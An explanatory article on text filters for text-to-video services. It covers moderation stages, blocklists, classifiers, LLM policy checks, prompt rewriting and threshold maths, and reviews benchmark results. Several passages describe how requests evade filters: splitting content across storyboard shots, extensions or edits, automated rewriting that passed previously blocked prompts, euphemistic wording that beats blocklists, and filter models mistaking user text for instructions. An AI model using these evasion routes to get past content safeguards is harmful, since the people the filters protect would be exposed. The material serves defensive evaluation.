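# Text filters for text-to-video systems, and content split across prompts

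## How a text-to-video service handles a request

A text-to-video system is an AI model, together with the service around it, that turns written instructions into a video clip, now often with sound. The user types a prompt, from a few words to a long paragraph, and receives a short clip after a few seconds to a few minutes. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, for example, makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds, according to Google Cloud's *Generate videos with Agent Platform*. Film-makers use such systems to try out shots cheaply. Other people use them, or try to, for fake news footage, fraud, hate material, and sexual images of people who haven't consented.

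The companies that run these systems therefore check what users ask for. A text filter checks the written request and can block it before or during generation. Blocking it before generation saves computing power, because generating video takes a lot and filtering text takes hardly any. But a prompt is only a rough guide to the video it will produce, and one video can be made from several pieces of text submitted at different times. A filter that checks each piece separately may pass all of them, allowing a video that the service would have refused to make from a single request.

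Each company decides what to disallow. For Veo, Google's other video model, Google Cloud disallows violence, sexual content, hate, dangerous content and several more categories. It also blocks depictions of children and photorealistic celebrities unless the customer has the right setting or approval. OpenAI's Sora, a rival that closed in 2026, was stricter about people. Its programming interface, through which other companies' software sent requests, did not allow real people, according to OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora*. The same clip can therefore break one service's rules and be allowed on another, which makes filter results hard to compare across companies.

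### From prompt to clip

*Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes the usual order of checks at Runway, which sells video-generation tools. The user submits a prompt and may attach an image or a video. Runway runs these inputs through safety classifiers, models that sort content into categories such as acceptable and disallowed. The text filter is part of this input stage. If the inputs pass, the video model generates the clip. Runway then runs the clip through classifiers as an output check, and either blocks it or shows it to the user.

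In many services, a language model rewrites the prompt before it reaches the video model, a step users may not notice. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes a tool that adds scene description, camera motions, transcription and sound effects, because more detailed prompts give better video. Google switches it on by default for Veo 2. For the newer Veo 3.1, it is always on, according to the reseller Runware. OpenAI also used rewriting as a safeguard. Its *Sora System Card* (2024), a public account of the model's risks and safeguards, describes removing the names of public figures and replacing branded objects with generic ones.

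After rewriting, a service has both the user's prompt and the rewritten prompt that guides the video. A filter that checks only the user's prompt leaves the rewritten one unchecked, while checking only the rewritten prompt may block a request over a detail the user never asked for. Anyone testing a filter needs to know whether it runs before or after rewriting, but outsiders often can't tell. Google, for instance, returns the rewritten prompt to the customer only if the original had fewer than 30 words.

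The service then generates the video. Most current systems use diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and removes it bit by bit. According to the *Veo 3 Tech Report*, Google first compresses videos and their sound into a smaller numerical form, then trains a network to remove noise from noisy versions of it. To make a new clip, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. The text steers this process toward what the prompt describes, such as a dog on a beach.

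When the clip is ready, the output check runs, and it can examine more than pictures. OpenAI ran Sora 2's video frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions through its safety models, according to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). A customer of Google's service can usually tell which stage blocked something. An error message about the prompt means the input triggered a safety filter. If the customer asks for four clips and receives three, the output check has removed one. Google Cloud's *GenerateVideoResponse* lists fields for the number of removed clips and the reasons for removal. Clips that pass go to the user as files or links to files.

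### Seeds, and why one prompt gives different clips

In that last case, the prompt passed the text filter, but one of its clips was unacceptable while others were acceptable. The clips differed because of the random noise from which each one starts. A number called the seed fixes this noise. With Veo, a customer can choose any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295 as the seed. According to Google Cloud, repeating a request with the same seed and settings guides the model to the same video. If the customer gives no seed, the service picks one at random, and the next attempt will look different. Automatic prompt rewriting can change the result even when the seed is fixed, presumably because the rewriter may phrase the prompt differently the second time.

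The differences can matter for safety because no prompt specifies every detail, so the model has to invent the rest, such as faces, clothes, weather and background events. Google gives the example of a user who asks for a video of a civil conflict. The model could fulfil that request in many ways, including with a gory clip that the user may not have wanted. A text filter checks only the prompt, which is the same whether or not the resulting clip is gory, so it can at most estimate how likely the prompt is to lead to a bad clip.

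The chance of getting a disallowed clip from a prompt rises with the number of clips a user generates. If a prompt gives a disallowed clip for a share *p* of seeds, the chance that at least one of *n* clips with fresh seeds is disallowed is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance is about 19% for four clips and about 64% for twenty. The formula applies to any filter that passes a prompt once and then lets the user generate more clips from it. A test that generates only one clip per prompt will often miss this risk.

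Prompts written to produce disallowed images often fail to do so. When OpenAI tested GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst with such prompts in September 2026, 77.0% of them resulted in a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% resulted in an unsafe image being shown to the user.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a system produce content that its safeguards should prevent. The attack success rate is the share of such attempts that pass the safeguards and yield content judged harmful, so OpenAI's 1.09% is an attack success rate for images. This figure makes the safeguards look slightly more effective than they were, because most of those prompts led to nothing that needed blocking. If every block was correct, about 23% of the results were unsafe images, and the safeguards missed nearly 5% of those.

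Two other measures describe a filter more directly. Recall is the share of disallowed cases that the filter catches. The false block rate is the share of acceptable cases that it blocks. Neither means much alone, since a filter that blocks every request has perfect recall but a false block rate of 100%.

The first Sora system card gives full counts for one classifier, which predicted whether a picture showed a person under 18. OpenAI wanted to reject realistic pictures of children and allow everything else in the test, including non-sexual drawings and animations of children.

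| Pictures tested | Correct verdict | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | Flag | 1,555 | 34 | 1,589 |
| Realistic adults | Pass | 36 | 1,334 | 1,370 |
| Fictitious adults | Pass | 7 | 958 | 965 |
| Fictitious children | Pass | 323 | 727 | 1,050 |

The classifier's recall is 1,555 out of 1,589, or 97.9%. Its false block rate depends on which acceptable pictures are counted. The rate is 36 out of 1,370, or 2.6%, for realistic adults alone, and 366 out of 3,385, or 10.8%, for all acceptable pictures. Nearly all of the increase comes from drawings of children. This classifier worked on pictures, but a text filter's rates are calculated the same way, so it helps to know which acceptable cases were counted there too.

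Suppose one request in a thousand is disallowed, and a filter has 97.9% recall and a 2.6% false block rate. Out of a million requests, it will catch about 979 of the 1,000 disallowed ones and block about 26,000 allowed ones. OpenAI published both rates for Sora 2 by category. For violence and gore, the safeguards blocked 95.10% of unsafe outputs and allowed 97.00% of harmless ones through, a false block rate of 3%.

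Sora's documents are unusually detailed. Google's report on Veo 3, by comparison, states that its mitigations reduced violations but gives no rates. However, the Sora service has closed, so outsiders can no longer repeat the tests on it. OpenAI announced the closure on March 24, 2026, when Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The website and app closed on April 26, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, and the programming interface followed on September 24. The model itself may return. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, describes talks to let a film start-up adapt it, with no deal as of October.

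### One video from several prompts

Everything so far assumed one prompt and one clip. Current tools allow a good deal more than that.

A storyboard is a list of shots, each with its own text, from which the service makes one connected video. Sora had a storyboard tool. Among current services, Runway released a feature called Multi-Shot in the spring of 2026, according to the newsletter jerrodlew; it links wide, medium and close-up shots that share characters and settings. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a research model that takes a timeline written in advance. Each entry is free text with a start time and an end time, addressed to a character or to the scene, and entries can overlap. When the texts of a storyboard arrive together, a service can check them as a whole or shot by shot. If it checks them shot by shot, it can miss content split across the shots, just as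 it can miss content split across separate requests.

Extending a video means adding to a finished clip. Google Cloud has a setting that lengthens a video based on a new text prompt. Sora's interface allowed up to six extensions, for a total of 120 seconds, and the model used the whole earlier clip as context for each new segment. A two-minute Sora video could therefore come from seven prompts, submitted one at a time.

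Google Cloud's *Edit videos* describes two ways to edit an existing clip. A customer can send the video back with a new instruction, or refer to an earlier exchange by its identification number and continue from there over several turns. The second method requires Google to store the earlier exchange. Google Cloud's *Generate videos from text prompts* gives a limit of 7 days for this storage, while the editing page gives 14. Under either limit, the service temporarily holds the history it would need to check the whole sequence.

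Edit instructions tend to be short and to depend on the video for their meaning. One of OpenAI's own examples was "A second monster comes out right after." A reader can tell that this request is harmless only by knowing the earlier clip, in which a chubby purple monster climbs out of a fridge. With a different earlier clip, an equally bland sentence could be a request for something the service forbids. OpenAI reported that, before Sora's launch in 2024, its outside testers built on clips they had already generated to reach disallowed content that they could not get from a single prompt.

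The newest approach lets the user change the instructions while the video is being made. With most services, the user still prompts, waits and gets a finished object, according to Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026). GWM Worlds 2, which Runway presented as a research preview in September 2026, streams 24 frames a second for as long as the session lasts. The user can flood a room, bring on a dust storm or tell a character to speak, and the video changes as it plays. The model generates each new frame using the opening description, the current instructions and a window of recent frames. An old instruction eventually drops out of that window, but its visible effects can carry over into later frames.

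Live control also makes it less clear what counts as a prompt. In Runway's demonstration, users mostly press keys, and each key triggers a prewritten text. A service could check all those texts before the session begins, but it could not know in what order a player will use them. Several people can also share one session, with one moving a character and another directing the weather, so the text behind a single video may come from several users. Because viewers watch the frames as they appear, the service cannot check a finished clip before anyone sees it.

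## Choosing a text filter

A text filter saves computing power by blocking disallowed requests early. With live video, the input check is also the only one that runs before the viewer sees the output. McDowell said that when Runway tested its live system, the input check blocked the most problematic content, but borderline requests sometimes got through.

Filters differ in what they can detect in a text, how long they take, and which acceptable requests they refuse by mistake. Judging any of these differences requires a list of what to refuse.

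### What the filter has to cover

*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives such a list for its benchmark, a fixed set of 4,400 prompts for testing the safety of video models. The list draws on the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and the language model LLaMa-2, and on a survey of dozens of AI safety practitioners. It has 12 categories, or 14 if the three types of the last category, temporal risk, are counted separately. Temporal risk covers videos whose frames look harmless one by one but not in sequence. The table compares these categories with Runway's usage policy (2026) as it stood in March.

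| Benchmark category | What it covers | Closest rule in the provider's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | Nudity and sexual acts | Ban |
| Borderline pornography | Overly sexualised scenes without nudity or sexual acts | Limits in some cases |
| Violence | Physical aggression or harm, including self-harm and animal cruelty | Ban on graphic violence, incitement, animal abuse and promoting self-harm |
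| Gore | Excessive blood or severe injuries | Ban |
| Disturbing content | Grotesque and horror elements | No specific rule |
| Public figures | A celebrity's likeness without authorisation | Ban on using anyone's image, video or audio without permission |
| Discrimination | Demeaning stereotypes of a group | Ban on content that dehumanises or promotes discrimination |
| Political sensitivity | Derogatory depictions of politicians, sensitive historical events, hate symbols | No specific rule |
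| Illegal activities | Drug use, theft, kidnapping, murder and other crimes | No general rule |
| Misinformation and falsehoods | Fake news and conspiracy theories | Ban on fraud, impersonation and deliberate deception |
| Copyright and trademark infringement | Protected works and logos without authorisation | Ban on content that may violate intellectual property |
| Sequential action risk | Harmless frames that form an unsafe action | No specific rule |
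| Dynamic variation risk | One thing changing into another, with an unsafe result | No specific rule |
| Coherent contextual risk | Harmless elements that become unsafe when linked over time, such as subtitles | No specific rule |

The two lists don't match well. Runway's policy begins by banning any sexualisation of children, and it applies a stricter standard to all other content when a child appears. The benchmark has no category for children, so a good score on it doesn't show that a filter protects them. Runway also names non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual pictures of people who haven't agreed to them), which the benchmark doesn't list separately. An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make such pictures, began to apply in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

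In other places the benchmark is much broader. It counts any depiction of theft or murder as an illegal activity, so a filter would have to refuse most crime dramas to get a perfect score. A service that wants film-makers as customers would have to change those categories before using them as its rules.

Some rules also depend on facts that aren't in the prompt, such as whether a person agreed to appear or whether the user has a licence for a logo. OpenAI gives the example of a protest scene, which is legitimate in a film but becomes disinformation if someone presents it as news. The company considered it neither practical nor advisable to prevent every problem of this kind. At most, a filter can apply a rough substitute, such as refusing all famous names, which will sometimes give the wrong result.

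### Word blocklists

A blocklist is a list of words and phrases that the service won't accept. The filter searches the prompt for each entry and blocks the prompt if it finds one. *T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared defences for video models and included the simplest kind of blocklist, which matches an entry even inside a longer word. A blocklist needs no AI model and adds almost no delay, and the service can tell exactly which entry caused a prompt to be blocked.

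A keyword list also makes silly mistakes. If "kill" is on the list, the simplest filter refuses a cooking video about knife skills because "skills" contains "kill". Matching whole words would fix that, but if "shoot" is on the list, the filter still refuses a request from a director who wants to shoot a wedding in one take. The filter also misses any disallowed scene that the user describes in words that aren't on the list, and every language needs its own entries.

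Blocklists work best for things with fixed names, such as celebrities, brands and extremist groups, but they need constant upkeep. OpenAI built Sora's lists from its experience with earlier image models, its own search for new risks, and results from outside testers and early users.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from a large number of texts that people have labeled as acceptable or not. Training adjusts the model until its scores fit those labels. The model then scores each new prompt, usually between 0 and 1, for one or more categories, and the service blocks the prompt if a score reaches a chosen threshold. Liang and colleagues used Toxic-BERT, a small language model that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, with a threshold of 0.5. They rated the amount of computing it needs as medium, compared with low for a blocklist.

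A company doesn't have to train its own text filter. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free classifier for text and images, but not audio. The classifier returns scores, which the developer uses to decide whether to block the prompt, send it for review, or act against the user's account.

A classifier scores the whole text, so it can catch a request that contains no listed word. Its mistakes come largely from its training. Toxic-BERT was trained on online comments, where the harm is mostly insults and threats, so it may give a low score to a calm description of a mutilated body and a high score to a harmless family quarrel full of swearing. This may be why Toxic-BERT made little difference when Liang and colleagues tried it against jailbreaks.

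A benchmark can favor classifiers similar to the one used to build it. Miao and colleagues took 2,325 of their 4,400 prompts from a collection of 1.67 million that real users had written. They kept prompts that scored above 0.8 on Detoxify, the family of classifiers that includes Toxic-BERT, and reviewed those by hand. A similar classifier should do well on that half of the benchmark, because harmful prompts that Detoxify scored low were left out.

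### Language models with a written policy

A general language model can judge a prompt against rules written in ordinary prose. The service gives the model its policy and the user's prompt, and asks whether the prompt breaks a rule. The model returns a verdict, and a reason if the service requests one.

The result depends heavily on how well the policy defines its terms. Adobe, for instance, defines three grades of gore. Mild gore has very little blood and no dead bodies. Moderate gore can include a lot of blood on bodies and clothing, and surface wounds. Graphic gore means extensive blood, wounds or mutilation with an element of realism, "whether fictional or not". A language model can apply these grades to a battlefield scene, while a blocklist could only check for the word "blood". The service can also change a rule by editing the policy, whereas a classifier would need new examples and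 more training.

For Sora, OpenAI customised one of its GPT models to check for specific kinds of material, such as deceptive content and third-party content. The model received the prompt together with any uploaded image or video, because a prompt and an upload that are each acceptable can be disallowed in combination.

This kind of check costs more than a small classifier and takes longer. OpenAI ran it while Sora generated the video, which took a few seconds anyway, so the user didn't have to wait longer. But a request that failed the check had already used some of the computing power that a filter is meant to save. Live video has no such wait, so the input check has to be much faster, as McDowell points out. Language models needn't be slow, though. The one that Runway uses to check the frames of live video takes less than half a second on average.

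Errors often come from vague rules. If the policy forbids "excessive" violence without defining it, two prompts for nearly the same scene can get different verdicts. The filter model may also treat part of the user's text as an instruction to itself, which a blocklist can't do.

### Rewriting the prompt

Instead of refusing a request, a service can remove the disallowed elements and generate the rest. T2VShield, the defence that Liang and colleagues built, does this with a language model that can handle pictures as well as text. It works in four steps:

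1. The model explains what the prompt asks for on its surface, and what the user may intend.
2. From this explanation, it lists the risky elements and a way of dealing with each.
3. It rewrites the prompt, removing or replacing those elements or making them more abstract, and keeps the harmless part of the meaning.
4. It checks the new prompt for any remaining risk. T2VShield keeps only rewritten prompts that pass.

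A prompt for a medieval battle with a severed arm in the foreground might become one for the same battle with a dropped shield instead.

Liang and colleagues found that models often misunderstood the aim when given general safety instructions without concrete examples. They therefore gave T2VShield a store of 143 acceptable and 717 harmful videos, each with its text, from which it retrieves examples to guide the rewriting. It weights text at 70% and pictures at 30% when measuring how similar two examples are.

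Producing the new text takes several rounds with a large model plus a search, so it uses more compute than a single verdict. The video model can't start without that text, so OpenAI's way of hiding the delay won't work here.

A rewriter can leave something harmful in the prompt, and it can also spoil an acceptable request. When it spoils a request, the user gets the wrong video with no error message, and the false block rate doesn't include the mistake because the service hasn't blocked anything. Removing a detail from the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the video will leave it out, since the video model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open.

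Companies differ on when to rewrite a prompt and when to refuse it. OpenAI rewrote the prompt if a Sora user asked for the style of a living artist, while Runway prohibits attempts to imitate a known living artist.

### How providers combine filters

Sora used all four kinds. OpenAI kept blocklists for various categories, ran a moderation classifier on prompts and uploads, added the customised GPT for difficult topics, and rewrote prompts before generation.

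One filter's result could also change how another worked. OpenAI used a classifier to check whether the text referred to someone under 18. If it did, OpenAI applied much stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content. If an uploaded picture showed someone under 18, OpenAI refused to animate it. This approach lets a service be stricter about children than about everyone else, but if the age check misses a child, the ordinary thresholds apply.

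Adding a second filter catches fewer additional prompts than its own miss rate suggests. Suppose a service blocks a prompt when either of two filters flags it, and each filter misses 10% of disallowed prompts. If their misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But both filters work from the same text, and a prompt with little sign of harm is hard for either to catch, so the combined miss rate will probably be between 1% and 10%. A second filter can also nearly double the number of acceptable prompts blocked. Two filters that each block 1% of acceptable prompts will together block nearly 2% if they block mostly different ones.

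### Where to set the threshold

Suppose again that one prompt in a thousand is disallowed, this time 100 out of 100,000. A filter with 97% recall and a 1% false block rate correctly blocks 97 prompts and wrongly blocks 999, so only about one block in 11 is correct. The traffic figures are hypothetical, but 97% is close to the recall OpenAI measured for nudity at Sora's input stage.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. In the next table, the middle row shows the filter just described, and the other two rows show what might happen if the service raised or lowered its threshold. These rates are invented too.

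| Score needed for a block | Recall | False block rate | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 0.2% | 90 | 200 |
| Middle | 97% | 1% | 97 | 999 |
| Low | 99% | 3% | 99 | 2,997 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 7 more disallowed prompts and blocks 799 more acceptable ones, or about 114 wrong blocks for each extra catch. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 2 more, with 999 wrong blocks for each. The last few disallowed prompts add the most wrong blocks per catch because their scores are close to those of many acceptable prompts.

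How readily a filter should block prompts depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *M* be the harm from passing a disallowed prompt and *B* the harm from blocking an acceptable one. If a prompt has probability *q* of being disallowed, the expected harm is *qM* from passing it and (1 − *q*)*B* from blocking it. The service should therefore block when *q* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *M*). If passing a disallowed prompt is 99 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one, the service should block any prompt with more than a 1% chance of being disallowed. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

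The same formula supports stricter thresholds for prompts about minors, because *M* is far larger for them. *M* also depends on the rest of the system. A good output check lowers *M* because it may block the video from a missed prompt before anyone sees it, but live streaming raises *M* again.

The formula is valid only if the classifier's score is a true probability, and often it isn't. If half of the classifier's training examples were harmful but only one in a thousand prompts in real traffic is harmful, its scores will tend to be too high. The service has to test its threshold on a realistic mix of prompts.

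Published figures can be misleading in the same way. OpenAI reported that Sora's filter against deceptive election content had a recall of 98.23% and a precision (the share of blocks that are correct) of 88.80% on about 500 artificial prompts. Assuming half of those prompts were disallowed, the filter wrongly blocked about 12% of the acceptable ones. At that rate, if one prompt in a thousand were disallowed, fewer than one block in a hundred would be correct. The filter would probably do better in practice, since most everyday prompts have nothing to do with elections. Still, the 88.80% depends on the test's mix of prompts and wouldn't carry over to a working service.

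A second filter can remove many of the wrong blocks. In the example with 100,000 prompts, the service could have a language model recheck the 1,096 blocked ones. If the model upheld 97% of the correct blocks and cleared 90% of the wrong ones, 94 correct and about 100 wrong blocks would remain. The expensive check would handle only about 1% of the traffic, but it couldn't catch the three prompts that the first filter missed.

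### When the rules change

A filter can also start making more mistakes when the provider changes its rules, even if the filter stays the same. In November 2026 Runway revised its policy on fictional violence. The policy now allows sword fights, gunfights and horror unless the content is designed to cause real-world harm, according to gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026), a summary of Runway's announcement. The limits on graphic gore without context, non-consensual scenarios and the sexualisation of minors did not change. The summary describes the revision partly as a clarification that brings the written rules closer to what Runway's systems already allowed, so users may notice less difference than the new wording suggests.

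Suppose that 40 of the 100 disallowed prompts in the earlier example were for sword fights, and that the service now allows sword fights but doesn't change its filter. The filter still blocks about 39 of those prompts, and these blocks are now errors. The overall false block rate rises only from 1% to about 1.04%, but the rate for sword-fight prompts is 97%. A service that tracks only the overall rate wouldn't notice that it was still blocking nearly all the sword fights it had decided to allow.

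Film-makers are the most likely to run into this. The experience of more than 300 early Sora users suggested to OpenAI that artists need more freedom around some sensitive subjects than a general tool like ChatGPT gives them. Runway says it aims to prevent inherently harmful content while preserving creative freedom. Benchmarks, however, can favor stricter filters. Miao and colleagues use a definition of violence that includes sword fights, so a filter that correctly follows Runway's new rules would lose marks for allowing one.

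Runway's update also gave users a more structured way to report moderation errors, both wrong blocks and content that the system should have caught, according to gen-ai.news. These reports will probably be better at revealing wrong blocks than missed content, because a director whose fight scene is refused has more reason to complain than a user who wanted a disallowed video and got it.

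## What a filter catches when one prompt carries the whole request

A text filter's task is easiest when a single prompt plainly describes everything the video should show. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, found that a filter did very well in that case. The same filter did much worse on requests that never mention anything harmful, and some of the harmful videos came from users who apparently had no harmful intent.

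### Prompts that name the harm

Cao and colleagues' study is mostly about checking live video, but they needed a text filter for comparison. They asked a general model that can read both text and video whether to refuse each request. It took about 0.04 seconds per prompt, fast enough even for a live service.

The videos came from Self-Forcing, an open model that makes a five-second clip of 81 frames in seven chunks and shows each chunk as soon as it is ready. The 374 unsafe prompts covered pornography, violence and gore, disturbing images, and actions that become harmful as they unfold. Each prompt named a subject, a harmful action, a setting and a camera move. About half described the harm from the start, and the rest began with an ordinary scene. Another 225 prompts described acceptable everyday scenes.

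The filter blocked 366 of the 374 unsafe prompts, a recall of 97.9%, and none of the acceptable ones. The eight unsafe prompts it let through didn't produce any harmful video. Cao and colleagues measure a defence by exposure, the number of harmful frames that reach a viewer before the defence acts. The text filter reduced average exposure from 46.25 frames per unsafe prompt to zero, which none of the checks on the video itself achieved.

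That zero depends on an automatic harm judge. When 50 people reviewed 790 chunks of video, the judge's recall was 82.8%, counting borderline chunks as harmful, so it might have missed something in one of the eight videos. Still, the eight prompts were probably milder than the rest, or described things this model draws badly. Across all 374 unsafe prompts, the judge found no harm in the videos from 22%. If the eight had been typical, the chance of all their videos being judged harmless would have been well below 1%.

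The same 22% means that 74 of the 366 blocked requests would have given a harmless video, at least with the seed in the test. Those blocks were still correct, because the requests themselves break the rules and another seed might have given a worse clip. But harmful text leads to harmful output much more reliably for some subjects than for others. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the source of the image test described earlier, only 10.4% of the prompts meant to produce sexual images gave a safe image, compared with 83.1% for violence and gore. A sexual prompt that gets past a filter is therefore probably much more likely than a violent one to produce a harmful picture.

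Cao and colleagues attribute the filter's near-perfect score to the test itself, in which every unsafe prompt explicitly states what it asks for. After automated rewriting, the filter accepted 154 of the 366 requests it had blocked. Undefended exposure on those 154 was 14.93 frames, compared with 46.25 on the benchmark. The 97.9% figure is a fair estimate for users who ask plainly and give up when the service refuses.

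### How much "none of 225" proves

The filter wrongly blocked none of 225 acceptable prompts, but by the usual 95% standard its false block rate could still be as high as roughly 1.3%. If a filter wrongly blocks a share *f* of acceptable prompts, the chance that it blocks none of 225 is (1 − *f*)²²⁵, which is about 5% when *f* is 1.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

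The test results are consistent with this filter wrongly blocking anywhere from none to 13,000 of a million acceptable requests. To show that the rate of wrong blocks is below 0.1%, a tester would need to run about 3,000 acceptable prompts without a single wrong block.

More prompts of the same kind wouldn't show how often filters block harmless requests in general, though, because everyday scenes are easy to recognise as acceptable. Most wrongly blocked requests look dangerous. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for image models, has 4,600 harmless prompts chosen because a cautious system might refuse them. It also has 1,785 unsafe prompts, so that a system can't do well just by accepting everything.

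OpenAI tested Sora 2 on harder material, using prompts that its testers had written to challenge the safeguards. The share of harmless content wrongly blocked ranged from 0.89% for extremism and hate to 5.40% for self-harm. Those rates cover all the safeguards, including the output check, so the text filter alone may have done better or worse.

Cao and colleagues also have a harder set of 130 acceptable prompts, which request ordinary footage in settings where something could look bad, such as an amateur boxing match. The filter that had blocked none of the 225 everyday prompts blocked 27 of these, or 20.8%.

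### Requests that never name the harm

The boxing prompts belong to a set of 509 requests that never name any harm. Cao and colleagues fixed the set before generating any video and dropped none of them afterwards, so the results don't depend on picking prompts that happened to work. They wrote four families of requests and reused the 225 everyday prompts as a control.

| Family | What the requests describe | Requests | Blocked | Harmful video | Average exposure with no defence |
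|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | A situation that is unsafe to show, with the unsafe part left out | 150 | 37.3% | 30.7% | 11.78 frames |
| Compositional | Details that are harmless separately but unsafe together | 132 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 5.94 frames |
| Drifting | A harmless scene that changes into something unstated | 97 | 17.5% | 9.3% | 2.23 frames |
| Ordinary requests in risky settings | Boxing, a slaughterhouse line, a life drawing class | 130 | 20.8% | 23.8% | 9.68 frames |
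| Everyday control | Acceptable everyday scenes | 225 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.36 frames |

The filter blocked 21.8% of the 509 requests, and 21.2% of the videos were harmful. Cao and colleagues describe all 509 as written with an unsafe intention, but the total includes the 130 ordinary requests. Leaving those out changes the results little, with 22.2% of the other 379 requests blocked and 20.3% of their videos harmful. The harm judge labeled 2.7% of the everyday videos in the control as harmful, far less than in any other family, which shows how much of the measured harm could be the judge's own error.

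The two overall figures show that the filter blocked about as many requests as it needed to, but it may have blocked the wrong ones. Cao and colleagues don't report how many of the harmful videos came from blocked requests, so the filter's recall here is unknown. If its verdicts were unrelated to how the videos turned out, it would have caught only about 22% of the harmful ones.

For the compositional family, the filter blocked 11 requests, and 22 of the videos were harmful. Even if every block was correct, half of the harmful videos came from requests that the filter passed.

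One of the compositional scenes is a butcher's shop in summer after three days without power. The shop and the power cut are each harmless, but together they imply rotten meat. The filter received all the details in one prompt, yet it blocked a smaller share of this family than of any other except the control. A split request spreads such details over several prompts. Giving a filter all the prompts at once may therefore not be enough, because it must still infer what the details imply together.

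Of the 132 compositional requests, 110 produced harmless videos, so it was reasonable for the filter to pass most of them. A filter strict enough to block the other 22 would probably block many harmless scenes too.

Harm is less common in these families than in the benchmark, but it is serious when it appears. Undefended exposure averaged 7.91 frames across all 509 requests, and 37.27 frames, nearly half the clip, across the requests whose videos were harmful. Letting a request from these families through therefore carries a moderate chance of a very bad result.

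The way a request is told also affects whether the filter blocks it. The filter blocked 64.0% of the implicit requests that opened on a harmless scene and 24.0% of the same requests without that opening. Perhaps the harmless opening made the turn that followed look deliberate. This is a reason for providers to test each request in more than one form, since either figure alone would misrepresent the filter.

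### When the user wants nothing harmful

A filter might be able to infer what a user has left unsaid. Ordinary requests in risky settings are harder to filter because there may be nothing unsaid to infer. Examples include requests for a boxing match in a small gym, a slaughterhouse line for a report on the food industry, or a life drawing class. The judge found 31 of the 130 videos made from such requests harmful.

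A filter that read intent perfectly would pass all 130 requests, because no user wanted anything harmful, and viewers would get 31 harmful videos. The real filter blocked 27 requests and misjudged the user each time, though some of those blocks may have prevented a harmful video. Better language understanding can't prevent the harmful videos, because the harm comes from what the video model adds to the prompt.

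The filter could instead try to predict whether the video will be harmful. By the threshold rule given earlier, a 23.8% chance of harm means that the service should refuse all 130 requests if a harmful video is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a wrong block. Most services would say it is, so they would have to refuse everyone who asks for a boxing video, including the 99 users in this test whose videos would have been fine. A check on the finished frames can separate those 99 videos from the 31 harmful ones.

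*TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a prompt for two men having a heated argument in a parking lot. A picture could show only the argument, but a video model has to generate the next several seconds, and shoving or punching is a plausible continuation.

Their defence tries to predict those seconds from the text. A language model divides the scene into a beginning, a middle and an end, and rates the risk of each stage by what it shows, what led to it, and what seems likely to follow. If any risk is too high, the defence rewrites the story from that stage on, for example so that the men never touch. Zou and colleagues report that this reduced the attack success rate by 52.44% on average.

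This approach suits the problem better than looking for bad intentions. But it works with the likely continuation, while the seed determines the actual one. A director who wanted the argument to end in a shove also gets a calmer scene they didn't ask for.

The 23.8% figure is itself open to some doubt. The judge checks for nudity, among other things, and a life drawing class normally has a nude model, just as a slaughterhouse has carcasses. A service that allows artistic nudity or documentary footage would count fewer of these videos as harmful, and the study gives no separate figures for the three settings. The boxing requests are enough to support the argument, however, because a model can turn an ordinary bout into one so bloody that almost any service would refuse to show it.

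### Other filters, and requests that include a picture

The filter in these tests was a capable general model. Simpler filters can do far worse, especially when the harm lies in the order of events. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper with the same lead author, tested a word blocklist on 125 prompts from *T2VSafetyBench* that describe harm unfolding over time. The blocklist stopped five of them (4.0%). The benchmark's prompts for this kind of harm are deliberately euphemistic, so they contain few words that a list could match.

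The general model did much better on unsafe sequences of actions. These made up 74 of the 374 unsafe prompts in the streaming test, and the model missed eight prompts in total, so it blocked at least 66 of the 74, or 89%. But those prompts named the harmful action, so the gap between 4% and 89% comes from the prompts as well as the filters. Running both filters on the same prompts would show how much each contributes. Cao, Guo and colleagues also had to reconstruct a typical blocklist from open-source tools because providers don't publish theirs. A well-kept private list might catch more.

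A filter can miss a harmful request even when the wording is plain. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaMA-Guard, a language model trained to spot unsafe text, on prompts that each came with a starting picture. The filter stopped 35% of the self-harm prompts, one of its better results. In that category, the text often determines whether the request is harmful. For example, given a picture of hands beside a knife, one prompt has the hands chop vegetables and another has them injure the person. The 35% is a rough figure because each category had only about 40 prompts, but it is far below 97.9%.

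The filter stopped none of the prompts in the misinformation category. One of the videos shows a phone smoking and exploding, which could spread a false claim about a real product. Whether the claim is false depends on the product and can't be determined from the text.

A starting picture also means the prompt no longer carries the whole request. In another of Ma and colleagues' examples, the user asks for two people to hug, and the picture shows that they are rival presidential candidates. Checked separately, neither the hug in the text nor the two politicians in the picture gives a filter a reason to block the request.

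## Why checking each prompt separately leaves a gap

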